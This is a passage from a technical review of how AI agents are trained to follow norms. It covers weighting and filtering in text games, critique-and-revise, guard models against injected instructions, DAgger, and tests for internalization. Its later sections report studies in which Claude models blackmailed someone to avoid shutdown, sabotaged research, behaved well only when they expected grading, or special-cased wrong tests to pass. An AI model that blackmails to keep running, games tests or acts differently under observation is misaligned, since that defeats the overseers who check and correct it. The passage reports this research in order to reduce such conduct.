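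The filtered agent with GALAD's data is a closer match because its generator learned from the same transcripts without weighting. The extra data raised its completion but also raised its harm from 1.48 to 2.16, which suggests that the transcripts themselves make agents more harmful, since players of adventure games often steal. GALAD scored 42% lower on harm. But the comparison agent still had its RoBERTa filter, so the two agents differed in both weighting and filtering. The experiment did not include an agent with the same data but no weighting or filter.

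In the agent with reversed weights, the generator learned most from the commands that Delphi rated as bad. The agent was otherwise the same as GALAD. Its harm score was 2.20, compared with 1.26 for GALAD, which shows that the direction of the weights matters a good deal.

These two agents also allow a rough estimate of the missing agent's score. If the RoBERTa filter reduces harm at all, removing it should put harm above 2.16. If favoring bad commands is worse than having no preference, harm without weights should be below 2.20. The missing agent would then score about 2.2, and the weighting would account for a reduction of roughly 40%. The estimate is uncertain because scores varied by up to 0.1 between runs, and the reversed agent made less progress, which may have kept it away from some opportunities for harm.

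In the last three rows of the table, the agent gets a second source of norms during task training. For the filter and the reward penalty, the team used a smaller version of Delphi, with under a billion parameters, because the full model was too slow. Even so, the filter made the agent up to five times slower, and harm rose slightly, from 1.26 to 1.33. The penalty was worse on both measures and reduced the agent's points by about a third.

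Ammanabrolu and colleagues take this as evidence that optimizing for reward and norms at the same time is hard, and that teaching an agent beforehand what not to do is easier. But the small Delphi model's mistakes seem a likelier cause than any general difficulty in combining the two goals. With an oracle's perfect judgments in place of Delphi's, the same kind of filter cut harm to 0.45, and completion fell only to 3.52.

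The oracle can only re-rank the commands the generator proposes, so the lists must often have contained a harmless option that GALAD did not choose. As expected from the lantern example, the generator makes harmful commands rarer, but the Q-learner still picks some of those that remain because they seem likely to earn reward.

Some harm is also hard to recognize from the command alone. In a published transcript from *Ballyhoo*, a circus mystery, a guard tears off his sunglasses to show the scars a lion left across his eyes. The agent soon repeats the question that upset him, "ask guard about pair", and the run ends with a label for harm to others. The command's wording is innocuous, so a norm model would have to understand the guard's reaction to detect the harm.

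### What later work has followed up

*Stay Moral and Explore* (Shi, Fang and colleagues) introduced MorAL, the closest successor to GALAD, and Shi's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Towards Capable and Ethical Text-based Game Agents*, describes it at length. MorAL uses almost the same weight as GALAD, one minus the probability that an action is immoral, but applies it to the agent's own play. The agent stores up to 50 of its best runs, ranked by game score and then by length. A RoBERTa norm model scores the actions in these runs, which affects their weights but not which runs are stored. The action generator retrains on the weighted examples every 2,000 steps, so the method combines GALAD's soft weights with the repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

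Shi tested MorAL on 15 of the Jiminy Cricket games and included the comparison that GALAD lacked. Shi measured immorality with the score Hendrycks and colleagues used, rather than GALAD's harm score.

| Version of the agent | Immorality | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator never retrained | 3.35 | 4.96 |
| Retrained on the agent's best runs, without norm weights | 3.62 | 7.16 |
| Retrained with norm weights | 2.81 | 6.78 |
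| Retrained with norm weights, and the generator also influences the choice | 2.11 | 5.83 |

The second and third rows differ only in the weights. Adding them cut immorality by 22% and lowered the completion score by 5%. Immorality fell in 14 of the 15 games. This is better evidence for soft weighting than the original GALAD experiment, because the effect is consistent and only the weights changed. The weights are needed because an agent that imitates its own highest-scoring runs without them plays much better but behaves slightly worse, as the first two rows show.

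The last row shows the full MorAL agent, which addresses the fact that the Q-learner doesn't account for norms. The agent makes its final choice by combining the Q-learner's ratings with the generator's probabilities, which get 14% of the weight. A command with a low generator probability is therefore less likely to be chosen, even after it has made the list. Immorality fell by another quarter without a norm model being used at decision time, but the completion score also fell by about a seventh.

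Some of that loss may be unavoidable. Shi points out that the player in *Zork I* has to steal a lantern to reach the next part of the map. Soft weights leave the theft possible, whereas a strict filter would stop the agent there. That may be an advantage in a game, but few people would want a real assistant to steal whenever a task required it.

*AWLS* (2026) also compares soft weights with a cutoff, in this case for training a robot hand on demonstrations. Weighting each demonstration by how much better than expected its actions were for the task raised success from 54.0% to 62.2%. Keeping only the better half of the demonstrations also helped, but less, because it threw away examples of useful situations and depended more on an imperfect ranking. Neither equal weights nor the same weights shuffled at random among the examples improved success, so the benefit came from matching weights to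 actions. Nobody ran the shuffled test for GALAD. The result concerns skill rather than norms, and a clumsy grasp in the training data is less of a problem than a theft.

Most recent work on the same games has returned to steering the agent as it acts. *Persona Dynamics* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reuses GALAD's action generator but uses a personality classifier to guide the choice among the candidate actions, adjusting the Q-learner's estimates at every step. *Patronus* (Sagar, 2026) replaces the single moral score with five, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and also uses them to re-rank actions during play.

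*Ethics in Action* (Li, Devidze and colleagues, 2024) trained the policy itself but took the moral labels from the games. Its agent learns to predict how much immorality will follow from an action, so it can accept a small wrong now to avoid worse ones later. GALAD cannot make that tradeoff because it weights each command separately. Li and colleagues suggest combining their method with generators like GALAD's and MorAL's in future work.

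A large language model can both propose and choose actions, so a separate generator is now less necessary. Developers could apply soft weighting directly to such a model. This would remove GALAD's Q-learner, which maximized only points and undid some of the weighting, unless developers added reinforcement learning afterward. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) uses a similar method for fine-tuning chat models. It computes a safety weight for each training example, keeps the examples with the highest weights, and uses the weights again in the loss.

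The closest work on agents, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), takes its norms from a formula for moral preferences instead of a norm model. The researchers used the formula to derive choices in economic games, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those choices. A small dataset was enough to change the model's behavior substantially, but a formula of this kind needs monetary payoffs, so it can't be applied to a case like that of a scarred guard. *MoralReason* (2025) notes that few studies have tried to align language-model agents with moral values, and that most of those are limited to such games.

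GALAD collected under 4% of the available points and MorAL under 6%, so neither experiment shows how soft weighting works in a strong player. Repeating GALAD with a stronger player would be practical now, because *TextQuests* (2025) has turned the same 25 games, with their moral annotations, into a test for large language models.

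## Training on actions that have been criticized and rewritten

Rejection and weighting both select from proposed actions, so if every proposal is bad, neither method gives the policy anything better to imitate. Critique-and-revise supplies a better example by having a model criticize the proposed action against a stated norm and rewrite it. The policy then trains on the rewrite.

### One email, step by step

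Suppose an agent answers email for a consulting firm and can read the firm's internal messages. A client asks why a report is late. In one of the internal messages, an analyst named Maria tells her manager in confidence that she is having medical treatment.

1. The agent proposes a reply, which explains that Maria is ill and promises the report for Thursday.
2. A critic reads the client's question, the draft and a norm: do not pass on what people have told you in confidence. It writes that the draft reveals a colleague's health to an outsider, and that the client needs only the new date.
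3. A rewriter reads all of this and produces a reply that apologizes, promises the report for Thursday and leaves Maria out.
4. The developers store the rewritten reply with the situation the agent started from, discard the draft and the critique, and fine-tune the policy to make the rewrite more probable.

One model can do all three jobs under different instructions.

The training loss is −ln πθ(b|s), where b is the rewrite and s is the situation as the agent will meet it in use, without the critique. If s included the critique, the policy would learn to write a discreet email after a warning, which it can probably do already. Leaving the critique out trains the policy to write the discreet email without a warning, although it may learn only the wording and not the reason behind it.

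### From Moral Stories to Constitutional AI

Researchers have checked actions against norms and revised them before training on the results. In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) collected 12,000 short stories from crowdworkers. Each story states a norm, a situation and a character's goal, then gives one action that achieves the goal while following the norm and one that achieves it by breaking the norm. A classifier given only the action distinguished the two kinds of action 84% of the time, compared with 92% when it was also given the norm. This improvement is a good reason to give a critic the norm in words.

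The researchers also had language models write the actions, and tried two decoders (procedures for producing text from a model) to improve them. The ranking decoder writes ten candidates and returns the one that the classifier rates highest. The refinement decoder starts from that action, predicts its consequence, writes ten new actions based on that consequence, and returns the best one. In one story, James wants to tire out his dog, and the norm is to keep pets on a leash. In the plain model's action, James takes the dog on long walks. In the ranking decoder's action, he takes it on a short walk every day. In the refinement decoder's action, he buys a leash and uses it on a long walk.

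When the request was to follow the norm, human raters gave the plain model's actions an average score of 0.69 out of 1, the ranked actions 0.86 and the refined actions 0.92. Some of the gain from 0.86 to 0.92 may come from the second batch of ten candidates rather than from the predicted consequence. Emelin and colleagues did not train a model on the refined actions, so every new action required repeating the whole procedure.

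Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, turned a model's revisions of its own replies into training data. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful in its reply, and it wrote that the hack would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. Finally, they told it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advised against the hack.

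The team repeated this cycle four times for each of 182,831 prompts, each time drawing a principle at random from a list of 16, the "constitution" of the title. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four cycles, mixed with ordinary helpful replies to keep it useful.

Crowdworkers who compared the models in conversation found the new model less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm. They found it less helpful than both. Bai and colleagues used it mainly as the starting point for a later stage of reinforcement learning. A model that predicts human ratings scored the revisions as less harmful with each cycle, but also less helpful. The first revision usually removed most of the harm.

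A model with 52 billion parameters got almost the same harmlessness scores when it was instructed to revise directly as when it wrote a critique first. Its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Smaller models benefited more from writing a critique first.

### Guards that send a plan back

*Constitutional AI* dealt with conversational replies. For an agent that acts, the critic is usually a guard model that checks each plan before the agent carries it out. *OSGuard* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a computer. When the guard blocks an action, the agent receives a brief reason and tries again from the same state, up to a fixed number of times. The feedback can also suggest a fix. In an example from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), an agent is about to publish a report containing personal identifiers, and the guard recommends removing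 them first.

TRIAD, the framework in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, includes a guard trained to write such feedback. At each step the guard, a 9-billion-parameter model, reads the task, the history and the proposed action, and returns one of three verdicts. "Proceed" lets the action run, "refuse" ends the task, and "update" sends the plan back with a written explanation. The guard checks each revised plan and allows at most three attempts. To build the training data, the researchers collected 5,288 agent runs, had GPT-5.4 write the feedback, and discarded any whose verdict contradicted the run's known label.

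In the main tests, an attacker inserted a harmful instruction into a legitimate task, either in the request or in text returned by a tool. Averaged over four agents, the guard cut the success rate of these attacks from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised completion of the legitimate tasks from 28.45% to 68.60%. The same 9-billion-parameter model without the special training let even fewer attacks through, about 5.5%, but the agents completed only 26.4% of the tasks. The untrained guard tended to refuse a whole plan when part of it was worth saving. The email about Maria is a similar case, because the client should get an answer and only one sentence has to be removed.

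Revision rarely took long. After an "update" verdict, the next attempt led to "proceed" or "refuse" 93.4% of the time.

TRIAD uses critique and revision but doesn't fine-tune the agent on the revised actions. The researchers trained only the guard, so an agent that runs without it is as easy to attack as before. Developers could add the missing step by pairing each approved revision with the history that led to the original plan, leaving out the feedback, and fine-tuning the agent on these pairs. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes updating the agent itself. In each round, the current policy attempts tasks, a verifier scores its failures, and the method turns them into repair examples for training the same policy. Imitating the failed runs directly would teach the agent unsafe actions, and a single reward for safety can produce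 an agent that refuses nearly everything.

### What rewriting adds to rejection

Rewriting gives the policy a training target even when none of its proposed actions pass the filter. If nearly all of the agent's drafts mention Maria's illness, rejection sampling will usually drop the client's question from the training set, while rewriting a draft keeps the question in.

The policy that training aims at is also different. Let R(b|s, a) be the probability that the filter and rewriter together turn a proposed action a into a final action b in situation s. An action that passes the filter stays as it is. The target is then

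π*(b|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · R(b|s, a)

where π is the old policy and the sum runs over everything it might propose. Rejection deletes the blocked proposals and scales up the rest, while rewriting moves their probability to the repaired versions.

In the earlier worked example, 20% of proposals break a norm and the filter catches 80% of those. Rejection left violations at 5% of the kept actions. If the rewriter repairs every violation that the filter catches, the missed ones make up 4% of all actions. This advantage is small and depends on the rewriter. If it fails on one in sixteen of the violations it receives, the total is back at 5%, and a worse rewriter leaves more violations than discarding the blocked actions would. A second check of the rewrites, as in TRIAD, reduces this risk.

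A less obvious drawback of rewriting is that the rewriter can produce text that the policy would almost never write, particularly if the rewriter is a different model, whereas under rejection every target is something the policy already produces. Training on examples from a source other than the current policy is called off-policy training, and the difference between that source and the policy is the off-policy mismatch.

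In Lee and colleagues' formula, the distance of a target r from the old policy is −ln Z + KL(r‖π′). Rejection sampling avoids the second term. If 5% of the agent's drafts are acceptable, the first term is 3.0 nats, and no method can avoid it. If the rewriter always produces one particular formal letter, which makes up 1% of the agent's own acceptable drafts, the second term is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. More than half of the total distance is then unrelated to confidentiality. The policy also has to learn the letter's length, tone and phrasing, and the changes to its weights may damage other abilities.

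A policy that rewrites its own draft after reading the critique usually stays closer to its original behavior. If the critique made every acceptable email 15 times as likely, their relative proportions would not change and the second term would be zero. If it made half of them 20 times as likely and the other half 10 times, the second term would be at most 0.11 nats, according to a bound that Lee and colleagues prove for this kind of steering.

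### Evidence on mismatch and lost ability

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of mismatch on models that reason at length before they answer. In their method, ThinkSafe, a frozen copy of the model writes the training replies after receiving an instruction to refuse harmful prompts. This instruction serves the same purpose as a critique but comes before the reply, and the researchers likewise remove it before training.

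Training on the model's own replies was compared with training on SafeChain, a set of safe replies by a much larger model. On Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, training on SafeChain lowered the average score on four reasoning tests from 44.95% to 39.86%, while training on the model's own replies lowered it to 43.97%. Training on the model's own replies also improved safety more. It lowered the average rate of harmful replies and unnecessary refusals from 48.2% to 29.7%, while training on SafeChain lowered it to 45.3%.

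Models also lose reasoning ability when they train on data from a model of similar size, so the loss does not come only from the difficulty of training a small model to copy a large one. Lee and colleagues used the same method to generate safety data with Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, then trained each model on the other's data. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. The DeepSeek model's safety score rose by 14.3 points, but it also lost some reasoning ability.

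The replies also differed in how predictable they were to the model before training. Qwen3-1.7B's own safety replies had a perplexity of 1.55, which means the model gave their tokens a geometric mean probability of about 65%. STAR-1, another set written by a larger model, had a perplexity of 7.35, or about 14% per token.

However, mismatch does not always reduce ability. Training on SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's reasoning score from 76.08% to 78.68%. On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, STAR-1 produced safer behavior than ThinkSafe, but reasoning dropped by about 3 points.

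ThinkSafe's replies come from the model itself, but they are fixed before training begins. As training changes the model, they become less like what it would write now, and they never include its current mistakes. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that this causes a further loss of ability. Their method, OPSA, instead corrects replies the model writes during training.

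The model in training, the student, writes a reply y to a prompt q without any special instruction. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the same prompt and reply along with a safety instruction c. At every token, training pulls the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In its basic form, the loss is

L = Σₜ KL(p_teacher(·|c, q, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_student(·|q, y₍<t₎))

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the reply before token t. Where teacher and student agree, the loss is zero and the student does not change. In the email example, the correction would fall mostly on the words where the draft turns to Maria, and would largely leave the greeting and the date alone.

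Fu and colleagues trained five models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the same set of prompts. In the table, the safety score is 100 minus the average rate of harmful replies and unnecessary refusals over five tests. The reasoning score covers mathematics, science and programming. Both scores are averages over the five models.

| Source of the training signal | Safety | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
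| None (original models) | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Larger model's replies (SafeChain) | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| Model's own fixed replies (ThinkSafe) | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| Corrections to its fresh replies (OPSA) | 89.7 | 67.9 |

OPSA improved safety the most, with almost no loss of reasoning ability. ThinkSafe reduced reasoning ability more than it did in the original experiments, perhaps because Fu and colleagues updated all of each model's weights, whereas Lee and colleagues had trained only a small set of added weights.

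Fresh replies explain only part of the difference between the last two rows, because OPSA also learns from the teacher's full probabilities instead of one sampled reply and uses a stronger safety instruction. Fu and colleagues chose this instruction from 30 candidates by counting how often each one turned the frozen model's unsafe reply into a safe one. When they trained three models with instructions that succeeded between 9% and 78% of the time, more effective instructions led to less harmful models in every case. The same presumably holds for critiques, because a policy can learn little from criticism that seldom changes the action.

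Lee and colleagues ran a similar method on Qwen3-0.6B with their own plain instruction and found a much smaller benefit. The method's rate of harmful replies and refusals was 28.9%, against 29.7% for ThinkSafe, and its reasoning score was 45.7%, against 44.0%. Training took 37.2 hours, while ThinkSafe took about 3 hours, including the time to generate its data.

OPSA's protection also varied with the type of attack. After OPSA, attacks that forced the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to begin its reply as if it were complying succeeded 3.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% after ThinkSafe. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against an attacker that keeps adjusting its prompts.

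### When one correction changes what comes next

These experiments correct one reply at a time. In a task with many steps, each action also determines which situations the agent meets later.

Suppose that during data collection the rewriter fixes the email before it goes out. The client receives a discreet reply, and the rest of the run continues from there. After training, the policy runs without the rewriter and still occasionally mentions Maria. The client writes back to ask how she is, and the policy has to answer a kind of message that never appeared in its training data.

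The reverse problem arises if developers record uncorrected runs and rewrite the actions afterward. Their data includes the client's question about Maria, which a well-trained policy will seldom receive, but lacks what the client would have written after the discreet email. The client might have asked why there was a delay, for example, which would test the agent's discretion again.

Researchers call this kind of difference between training and use covariate shift. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how it can lead to more mistakes. Suppose a policy imitates an expert and errs with probability ε at each step, measured in situations that the expert reaches. Over T steps, it may make as many as T²ε mistakes on average, because one error can lead to situations that its training didn't cover. For a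 20-step task with an error rate of 1%, the bound is 4 mistakes. If everything after the first error goes wrong, the average is about 2, compared with 0.2 if errors had no effect on later steps.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's corrections in the situations that the learner itself reaches.

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the record.
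2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels every situation along the way with the action it would have taken.
3. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data and train the learner again.
4. They repeat the last two steps and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the email task, the critic and rewriter together act as the expert. DAgger lets the agent's mistakes happen, so the client has to be simulated. The simulated client receives the agent's actual email, including the part about Maria, and asks how she is. The rewriter then supplies a good answer, and the question and answer go into the training set.

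After enough rounds, the number of extra mistakes grows roughly as uTε, where T is the length of the task, ε is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the total grows in proportion to T rather than its square. For norms, u depends on the breach. An apology may repair the damage from a rude email, but nobody can make the client forget being told about Maria's illness. If one disclosure added to the cost of every later step, u would grow with T, and the guarantee would be no better than that for ordinary imitation.

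*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to agents that repair software. At each turn, a random draw determines whether the student or a stronger teacher acts, and the teacher acts less often as training proceeds. The teacher labels every turn, whichever model acted. Its early involvement matters because a weak student acting alone soon gets stuck, and correcting a hopeless run is of little use.

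| Training method | Solved by 4B student (%) | Solved by 8B student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| Token-by-token correction of the student's own runs | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger with mixed runs | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The columns show SWE-bench Verified results for students with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The middle row uses the same general approach as OPSA. Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's probabilities differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. With plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 nats to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

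*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler method for the same kind of task. The student starts each run, and an expert takes over at a random point in the first 30 turns and finishes it. The researchers kept only runs that passed the software tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. A 7-billion-parameter student trained this way solved 14% more problems than one trained to imitate complete expert runs, and a 32-billion-parameter student solved 13% more. DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to this method, because everything after the handover follows from the expert's actions, but each run reaches an end that developers can check.

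These software experiments didn't measure norm-following, but a handover can also show an agent what to do after it breaks a norm. If the expert takes over just after the agent has disclosed Maria's illness, it can demonstrate telling Maria and asking the client to keep the matter private. Developers can mask the disclosure itself, as Slinko and colleagues masked harmful steps. Such runs teach the agent to repair a disclosure but not to avoid one, so developers would also need runs in which the expert takes over just before the agent sends the email.

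## What the policy has learned once the filter is removed

A policy has internalized a norm if it complies with the filter off, even in situations the filter never scored. Training on approved actions does not guarantee compliance without the filter, in familiar situations or new ones, and Yu's agent still made forbidden calls in 28.8% of its runs on new tasks. Few of the experiments described so far tested whether compliance extends to unfamiliar kinds of situations.

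### How to test for internalization

In the email example, developers train the agent on replies that leave out Maria's illness. They then switch off the critic and the rewriter and give the agent the tasks below.

| Tasks | Example | What compliance would show |
|---|---|---|
| From the training data | The same client asks about the same late report | Training changed the policy, though perhaps only for these cases |
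| New, but of the same kind | A supplier asks why another employee missed a meeting, and the agent has read about that employee's divorce | The policy learned a rule about colleagues' private lives, not just particular replies |
| Of a different kind | A competitor sends the firm its confidential bid by mistake while the agent is pricing the same contract | The policy learned something broader, such as respect for confidences |
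| Any of these, after training for another goal | Developers train the agent to close requests faster, then repeat the tests | The compliance survives training that does not reward it |

If the agent protects Maria but tells the supplier about the divorce, it has probably memorized replies. If it keeps the divorce private but uses the competitor's bid, it has learned a narrow rule, which may be enough for an agent that only answers routine email. If it does well until developers train it for speed, they will have to do the norm training last or repeat it after every later stage. The tests show where the agent stops complying, but no set of results can prove that it is following the norm itself.

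A simple measure is the share of the filter's benefit that remains without the filter:

retained share = (v_old − v_new) / (v_old − v_filter)

Here v_old is the original policy's violation rate without the filter, v_filter is its rate with the filter, and v_new is the fine-tuned policy's rate without the filter, all on the same tasks. In the earlier worked example, v_old was 20% and v_filter was 5%. If v_new were 11%, the fine-tuned policy would have retained 9/15, or 60%, of the filter's benefit. The violation labels should come from a source other than the filter, because the filter's labels omit the violations it misses. For Yu's agent, the filter itself supplied the labels, so v_filter is zero and the retained share is 23%.

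Developers also need to remove any signs that a filter is present. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The resulting model cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot until the researchers added a prompt saying that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. An agent trained under a norm filter could conceivably learn the opposite association and behave well only when its instructions suggest that its actions will be reviewed.

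The test itself can be a cue of this kind. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* summarizes a study in which models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about a possible evaluation, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A test can therefore understate good conduct as well as overstate it. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

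### Refusals that taught little

Anthropic has published unusually thorough tests of this kind, prompted by its finding that Claude 4 models sometimes used blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to train this behavior out.

The main test uses three honeypots, scenarios in which a model can reach its goal by acting unethically. In one, the model reads a company's email and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The other two tempt the model to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. Averaged over the three, Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time. Anthropic published the scenarios after pretraining the model, so the model could not have read about them.

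The first remedy was rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The researchers had Claude invent tens of thousands of similar scenarios and used a language model judge to help select about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the bait. After training on these 30 million tokens, the model still took the bait 15% of the time in the test. With v_filter at zero again, the retained share is 7/22, or 32%, not much better than Yu's 23%. Selecting transcripts with a preference model, which predicts human ratings, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model was itself poorly calibrated about proper conduct in such situations.

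The researchers then generated new transcripts, this time instructing the model to be open about its uncertainty, reject deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. With the best version of the instructions, the misalignment rate fell to about 3%. The results were similar when every method used exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

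Two of the published transcripts show what changed. In the one written without extra instructions, an assistant that assesses damage to fishing vessels competes with a system called NeptunAI, which staff emails suggest sabotaging. The assistant describes at length how its goals will suffer if NeptunAI wins, then declines in one sentence. In the transcript written with those instructions, another assistant could improve its standing by altering performance data. It explains that this would be falsification and decides to finish its assigned work, document the problem and object through proper channels.

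Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples of admirable reasoning teach more than examples of correct behavior alone. Their experiment does not completely separate the effects of reasoning and behavior, because instructions to object openly and defer to humans probably also changed what the assistant did after refusing.

Even the better honeypot training had narrow effects. It did not reduce the misbehavior that the team found with a broad automated audit. Anthropic's released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on these synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Training on cases that resemble a test also makes the test less useful, because a low score is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

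### Advice, documents and stories

The most efficient data set that Kutasov and colleagues found consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It contains no honeypots. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests letting the defenses act alone only where the effects are small and reversible.

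Training on 3 million tokens of such advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of the best honeypot transcripts. The model trained on advice also did better on the separate audit than any other model compared.

| Training data | Honeypot misalignment (%) |
|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22 |
| Honeypot transcripts approved by the judge | 15 |
| The same, written under ethical instructions | about 3 |
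| A larger set of the same, 85 million tokens | about 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1 |
| Advice without the final rewrite | 19 |

The last row shows the effect of critique-and-revise. Claude drafted each piece of advice under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should think and behave. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the advice to fit it better. Without the rewriting step, training on these conversations about ethics lowered misalignment only from 22% to 19%, so nearly all of the benefit evidently depended on revising the advice against a written principle.

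The improvement from advice training is surprising because earlier chat training had done little for agents. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, reports that almost all of the alignment training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools. When the researchers repeated a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model, agentic misalignment fell slightly and then leveled off. The advice conversations also involve no autonomous action, so the chat format cannot fully explain why the earlier training did so little. But format does have some effect. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary harmful-request chats and varied the system instructions, honeypot scores improved faster, even though the tools were of no use in the chats.

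The team also tried training without any demonstrations of the tested behavior. They started with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. They trained it on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then added a small amount of generic chat training. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% rate is higher than the 22% in the table because it covers only the blackmail scenarios and comes from a model with much less safety training.

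Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. They narrated a character's thoughts as well as its actions, including how it set boundaries or stayed calm under criticism. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have the same effect.

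Models that recalled the constitution more accurately tended to blackmail less often, which suggests that they had done more than memorize it. However, models can apparently learn how Claude should act without always acting that way themselves. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did so. In a research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario called the AI by another name.

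### After further training

Training on documents and good chat data still helped after further training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and then trained all four with reinforcement learning. The document-trained versions kept their advantage throughout.

This was an easy test, because the reinforcement learning tasks targeted harmlessness and so rewarded the same kind of conduct. Training an agent to close requests faster would not reward that conduct, and the agent might learn that disclosing a colleague's illness ends a conversation sooner. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* states that its team also did not test whether improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every released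 model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but those models differ from earlier ones in many other ways.

Later experience at Anthropic has been mixed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The advice data therefore looks like an unusual success that followed many attempts, and other developers should not expect the same result from their first data set.

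Bad conduct learned in one task can spread to others. Astral Codex Ten recounts that in 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous and immoral advice on unrelated subjects. But a Claude model trained on cheating tasks kept its bad habits mostly to graded work. Nobody can yet reliably predict which of these patterns a given data set will produce, so developers have to test each time.

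### Clean answers that increased cheating

A policy can get worse even when a filter has approved every example it was trained on. Researchers showed this in 2025 with GPT-4o-mini and a set of small programming problems. Each problem came with test cases, one of which expected a wrong answer. A model could pass them all only by cheating, that is, by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that input.

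1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for incorrect ones. Under this instruction, it cheated 28% of the time, according to a language model judge.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats, which left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests and trained the model on the problems, its reasoning and its honest answers.
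4. They tested it on new problems of exactly the same kind.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts, cheating fell, as expected from training on honest answers. The increase therefore came from pairing text written under the instruction with prompts without it.

The researchers attribute this to the judge approving the final code while the reasoning before it still leaned toward cheating. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test case was incorrect. One task was to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to work around the error, decided to write the correct logic first, and produced an honest program. Training on such an example makes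 the honest program more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to think about working around tests when nobody has asked it to.

A second possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seems mostly unrelated to the trait, usually to models built on the same base. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterward, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a great deal before, cheated less. But every model cheated more when the training prompts lacked the instruction than when they included it, so subliminal learning cannot explain the whole effect.

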